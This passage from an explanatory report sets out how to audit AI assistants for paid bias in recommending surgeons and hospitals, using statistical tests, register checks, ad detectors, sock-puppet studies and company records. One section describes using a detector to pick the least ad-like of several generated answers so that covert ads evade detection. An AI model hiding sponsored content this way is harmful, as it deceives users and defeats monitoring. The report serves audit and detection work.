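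Payment is the hardest fact to change, since an auditor cannot make a surgeon pay, but hospitals could cooperate. Ten pairs of similar hospitals could let a coin toss decide which hospital in each pair buys ChatGPT ads for four weeks, and then swap. If ads have no effect on answers, as OpenAI promises, each hospital should appear in the organic answers about as often with ads as without them. A cheaper test is to compare ChatGPT's free plan with a paid plan that has no ads, which according to Qiu and Mei means any paid plan except Go. If the two plans recommend different names, ads could be the reason, but the plans may also run different models.

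The auditor then has to decide how many answers to collect. Suppose an assistant names a hospital's surgeons in 20% of its answers when the hospital is not advertising, and the auditor wants to be able to detect a rise to 30%. The number of answers needed in each arm (each version of the test) is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if advertising has no effect, about 5% of such tests will wrongly report one. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With shares of 0.20 and 0.30, n is about 290. Detecting a rise to 25% takes about 1,090 answers per arm, and a rise to 22% about 6,500.

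The smallest of these tests would cost about $46 and the largest about $1,040, at the eight cents per answer that Ibrahim and Zaki paid for a model with search. A bigger problem than cost is that an operator could ask 300 questions, find no significant difference and announce that its answers are unbiased. A test of that size would usually miss a rise of two percentage points, which could still redirect many patients if millions of people use the assistant.

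The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. Asking "Who is the best knee surgeon in Columbus?" 290 times reveals little about the answers to other phrasings, so the auditor needs many wordings. An auditor who tests 40 surgeons separately also needs a threshold stricter than the 5% level, because at that level about two will look favoured even if nobody has paid.

Answers to the same query vary, so an auditor must first measure that variation. In a study of ads served to AI agents, Pouryousef and colleagues sent 171 tools the same queries in five rounds, 15 minutes apart. They compared the ads using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of ads two replies share divided by the number of distinct ads across both. Repeated queries scored 0.938, meaning the ads were nearly identical. Similarity fell by 0.42 when the topic changed and by 0.40 when only the purpose changed, for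 instance from a bare topic to a request to buy. Because repeating a query changed the ads so little, the researchers could attribute these drops to the changes in the query.

Someone must also decide what counts as a recommendation. The result of the replication in *Just Ask for a Table* depended heavily on which model classified the replies, which is a good reason to have people check a sample.

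Finally, every result needs a date. *Does ChatGPT Have Ads?* (Batista, 2026) reports ads on 49.1% of US responses on 26 May 2026, 0.05% of responses on 14 June, and 51% of US responses in the week ending 3 July. The figures come from Batista's own company, but even if they are only roughly right, an auditor testing in mid-June would have concluded that ChatGPT hardly carried ads. OpenAI's advertising rules changed four times between March and August, according to Search Engine Journal. Operators also replace their models, and a new model can change which names are recommended as much as a new contract can. Auditors therefore need to repeat their tests and run both arms of each test during the same hours, so that an update affects them equally.

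### Checking names against outside records

An auditor can also check the recommended names against records that the operator does not control. Licensing registers show whether a surgeon exists and may practise, and disciplinary records show whether the surgeon has been disciplined. Ibrahim and Zaki used such records to find that most doctors recommended from memory were not in the city.

An auditor can use the same method to look for the influence of payment. Suppose 36 of the 120 knee surgeons in and around Columbus, or 30%, take bookings through Zocdoc. If 60% of the surgeons an assistant names are on Zocdoc, paying members appear twice as often as they would by chance. That alone does not prove favouritism, because surgeons who join a booking service may also have more reviews, more open appointments and better websites. The auditor should compare them with non-members who are similar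 in those respects, but some differences that no register records will remain.

Matching a professional to a register entry requires the specialty and address as well as the name, and a clean disciplinary record may only mean that no patient complained.

Lists of who pays are harder to get than lists of who holds a licence. Zocdoc shows its members to anyone who searches, but an outsider may have to compile a list of ChatGPT's advertisers by recording ads as they appear. American drug and device makers must report what they pay doctors, and the federal government publishes these reports in a database called Open Payments. The database does not cover what doctors pay booking services or AI companies.

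### Software that spots hidden ads

Native advertising is paid content written to look like the unpaid content around it. Researchers have trained software to detect it in AI answers, and this software could be used for arrangement (C), where the paid mention is inside the answer. A user could run it like an ad blocker, and a regulator could use it to scan thousands of replies.

Touché, a series of research competitions, held a task in 2025 in which teams could write ads into an assistant's answers, detect ads in answers, or do both. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the detection entries used transformers (neural networks that process each word in its context), and that these beat simpler methods based on word counts.

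A detector can score highly in testing and still miss subtle ads. In *TeamCMU at Touché*, Kim, Coelho and colleagues (2025) trained a simple detector on answers from Microsoft's Copilot and the search assistant YouChat, some with ads inserted by GPT-4. It was about 98% accurate on examples it had not seen, but it failed on ads that were implicit or blended more naturally into the text. The team then retrained it with harder examples, both indirect ads and neutral descriptions of real products.

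The team then used the improved detector to hide ads. A model wrote ten versions of an answer containing an ad, and the detector picked the one that looked least like advertising. This made the ads significantly harder to detect. An advertiser could do the same with any published detector, so a regulator may want to keep its own private.

Heineking and colleagues tested how well detectors work when advertisers change their style. They trained seven detectors on a public collection of 44,727 answers, about a third of which contained an inserted ad. They then rewrote the ads in the test answers in four styles, each either overt or covert and appealing to either emotion or reason. For the rewriting, they used both the models that wrote the original ads and newer ones. The table shows the hardest case for most detectors, covert ads in which newer models gave factual reasons.

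| Detector | F1 on familiar ads | F1 on covert, factual ads from newer models | Share of the covert ads caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, judging each word | 0.997 | 0.992 | 98.9% |
| BERT, judging each word | 0.985 | 0.944 | 90.5% |
| ModernBERT, judging pairs of sentences | 0.971 | 0.876 | 80.8% |
| MiniLM, judging pairs of sentences | 0.957 | 0.760 | 62.7% |
| Random forest, using word lists | 0.898 | 0.554 | 43.0% |

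F1 combines the share of ads a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 1 is a perfect score. The best detector performed almost as well after the change of style. The random forest, which is light enough to run on an ordinary phone, missed more than half of the covert ads. Overt ads were significantly easier to catch than covert ones in 26 of 28 comparisons, and emotional ads were significantly easier to catch than factual ones in 20 of 28. This is a problem for the driver, because a paid mention of a surgeon would probably be covert and factual, such as "Dr. Lee is board-certified and has an opening on Tuesday".

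Even the best scores would be lower in ordinary use, where ads may be much rarer than in the test. If 100 of every 10,000 answers contained a hidden ad, then at the study's error rates the best detector would catch nearly all of them and raise about 20 false alarms. The random forest would catch about 91 and raise roughly 530 false alarms.

In all these tests, a model added the ad to a finished answer. *AdSteer* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that ads can also be added while the model is generating the text. Heineking and colleagues have not yet tested their detectors on such answers.

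More fundamentally, these detectors recognise promotional writing but can't tell whether anyone paid for it. An assistant that praises a surgeon on merit may write the same sentence as one with a sponsor. The detectors would also miss an operator that only moves a paying surgeon from third place to first, because the change adds no promotional wording.

### Watching ads in the field

Researchers can also record the ads that real systems show. The largest such study of ChatGPT, published in August 2026, was a sock-puppet audit, in which researchers create simulated users and record what a platform shows them. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), written by three of the study's four authors for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, discussed it that October. Studies of recommendation systems, such as *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender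 to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), have used the same method.

Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes how a team created 91 accounts based on neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial or ethnic make-up. The accounts used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. Retail and information companies placed about 57% of the ads.

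Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods saw more ads. Each extra $1,000 of median household income was associated with 2% lower odds of seeing an ad, so the odds were about a third lower for a neighbourhood $20,000 richer. The researchers found no significant link with race, but warned that their sample was too small to settle the question. They also could not explain the link with income. Advertisers may have targeted poorer areas, or the simulated conversations may have differed.

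One figure is about one ad for every 35 conversations. *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026) reports that SE Ranking found ads on 25% to 30% of commercial queries. The two figures need not conflict, since SE Ranking asked mostly about things to buy and both rates depend on when they were measured.

Simulated users miss some ads. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026) describes tests in which the news site 404 Media found that advertisers can upload email addresses or phone numbers and target the matching ChatGPT users. Advertisers need a list of more than 25,000 entries to target people, but they can use shorter lists to exclude them. An advertiser that knew the email addresses of an audit's accounts could presumably keep its ads away from those accounts.

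Sock puppets are also expensive and sometimes legally risky. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, covered only four topics in one location over ten days, partly because of the cost of computing and constant human supervision. Platforms may ban fake accounts, and new accounts may not get the same content as long-standing ones. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) discusses the legal risk, which arises because researchers often have to hide that their accounts are fake.

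AI agents can now play the simulated users, which makes larger audits possible, but the agents have biases of their own. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) handles this by defining each persona from survey data and comparing results only within the same persona. If the agent playing a retired teacher clicks on health topics too often, it should do so in both arms of the comparison, and the error should largely cancel out.

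Pouryousef and colleagues looked for ads that reach an assistant through its tools by calling 355,460 tools that only return information. They confirmed ads in the results from 226 servers. Each tool's disclosure stayed the same whether or not the user wanted to buy. EasyList, a widely used blocklist for web advertising, matched only 4.5% of the 6,499 ad links, so ordinary ad blockers would offer little protection.

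Links can reveal a commercial relationship that the wording of an answer rarely shows. In the census, 41.7% of the ad links carried an affiliate parameter, a code that identifies who earns a commission. This is unusually direct evidence of such a relationship, though the researchers could not confirm that anyone was paid. Nearly 65% of the links hid their destination, most often behind a redirect on the tool operator's own site. An auditor who sees such a link on a surgeon's "book now" button has good reason to ask who is paid when someone clicks.

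### Evidence from inside the company

An outsider can show that an AI assistant favours a hospital, but can rarely show why. The hospital may have paid, but it may also be famous, have a well-placed website or come first in a directory. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is therefore only half right to argue that users cannot audit whether ChatGPT subtly favours a product without access to its training data or fine-tuning, the later training that adjusts a model's behaviour.

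The operator's records can often separate these explanations, as the table shows.

| Result of an outside test | Innocent explanation | Records that would help decide |
|---|---|---|
| Zocdoc's surgeons appear more often than similar surgeons | Web search often finds Zocdoc's pages | The partnership contract and the pages retrieved for each answer |
| A hospital appears more often once it buys ads | Its campaign also brought it press coverage | Logs of whether the answering model received its ads |
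| The free plan and an ad-free plan name different surgeons | The plans run different models | Model versions and system prompts for both plans |
| One hospital rises after a model update | The new training text mentions it more | Training rewards, test results and payments from the hospital |

Some of these records probably exist already. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how ChatGPT's ad system works in steps. A log of each step would show which hospitals bid and whether anything from the auction reached the model that wrote the answer.

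Records also make a better paired test possible. An investigator who has the original system prompt and a saved copy of the model can ask the assistant the driver's question hundreds of times with the sponsor's line in the prompt and hundreds of times without it. This directly measures commercial influence in Qiu and Mei's sense, which an outsider has to estimate from what the app shows.

The health department's Office of Inspector General and the Department of Justice can subpoena contracts, invoices and emails. Emails exposed the purpose of Practice Fusion's opioid alert. Under the False Claims Act, an employee or anyone else who knows that kickbacks led to Medicare bills can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The SEC also rewards people who report violations of securities law, which could cover paid recommendations of financial advisers.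 No comparable federal reward exists for reporting a law firm that buys recommendations.

Whistleblower suits over kickbacks may need outside tests to succeed. In *Martin v. Hathaway* (2023), the Sixth Circuit held that a kickback makes a Medicare claim false only if the claim would not have been submitted without it. A contract can prove the payment, but not that the payment led to the claim. If a paired test shows that an assistant names a surgeon in 20% of answers without the payment and 30% with it, about a third of the recommendations she received while paying would not have happened otherwise. The test cannot identify which patients received those recommendations, and a court might require that.

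A whistleblower also can't report a bias that nobody at the company has noticed, which may be the case if a model trained on completed bookings has drifted towards hospitals that pay. An outside test can find that drift, show investigators which hospital and dates to ask about, and put the managers on notice.

These methods don't work if the operator has deleted the evidence. Plaintiffs under the False Claims Act generally have at least six years to sue, but a technology company may have little reason to keep old prompts and models for even six months. A record-keeping duty could require operators to save the date, the model version, the system prompt, the names considered and any payment connected with them each time an AI recommends a professional. Financial advisers registered with the SEC must already keep most of their business records for five years.

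The main objection to requiring operators to keep logs is privacy, because an assistant's logs contain details of people's illnesses and debts. In 2025 the court hearing *The New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats that users had deleted, and OpenAI protested that this broke its promises to them. A narrower duty would avoid most of the problem. If a user were looking for a knee surgeon, the operator could keep the names and scores of the surgeons it considered without keeping her description of her knee. It could save the full text of only a small random sample of chats, with identifying details removed.

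Records have gaps too. A contract may call a referral payment an integration fee, and a preference instilled by training will not appear in any prompt. The fee looks more suspicious if outside tests show that the AI began ranking the payer's surgeons higher in the week the contract took effect. A law would need to use both kinds of evidence, because few of the skews found by outside tests could be punished without records, and investigators would not know which of millions of logs to examine without the tests.

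### An audit of the knee-surgeon question

A university group or a state attorney general's office could audit the driver's question as follows.

1. **Publish the plan first.** The auditor states the question, which is whether surgeons and hospitals that pay appear in organic answers more often than similar ones that do not. The plan also sets the smallest difference worth detecting, here ten percentage points.

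2. **List the surgeons.** From Ohio's licensing register and Medicare's files, the auditor lists everyone near Columbus who operates on knees. The list includes each surgeon's address, experience, reviews and disciplinary record, whether Zocdoc lists the surgeon, and whether the surgeon's hospital advertises on the assistant.

3. **Write 40 versions of the question.** Some ask only for a knee surgeon in Columbus, and others tell the whole story of the crash. A few describe the pain without mentioning surgery, to see whether the assistant suggests a surgeon or a physiotherapist.

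4. **Ask through the consumer app.** The auditor puts each version 15 times on the free plan and 15 times on a paid plan without ads, in the same hours and from Columbus. This gives 600 answers per arm, roughly double the minimum of 290, because answers to the same wording tend to resemble one another. Using both new and older accounts would show whether an account's history matters.

5. **Save the whole screen.** The auditor keeps the reply, the ads, the links, the time and any model version shown. Nobody clicks on the ads, since a click could charge the advertiser.

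6. **Check every name.** The auditor matches the names to the list by specialty and address, and counts invented surgeons separately. Two people classify a random sample of answers without seeing each other's work. An ad detector can flag answers for a closer look, but its alarms do not count as findings.

7. **Repeat the test monthly for six months.** The auditor adds a run whenever the operator releases a new model or changes its advertising rules.

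8. **Vary the payment.** Pairs of similar hospitals, probably in several cities, agree to buy labelled ads in alternate months, with a coin toss deciding which goes first. The auditor runs the same questions for their cities throughout. Ten pairs would be a modest start, because a thousand more answers about the same hospital do not make up for having few hospitals.

9. **Ask for the records.** If paying surgeons or hospitals lead similar non-payers by ten points or more in two consecutive months, the auditor sends the operator the results and asks it to preserve the contracts, prompts, logs and model versions for those dates. A regulator can then subpoena them and rerun the saved questions without any instruction or data that came from the payer. If the lead disappears, the payment was probably working through that instruction or data. If it remains, the regulator should look next at the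 training data, the directory and the pages the assistant reads.
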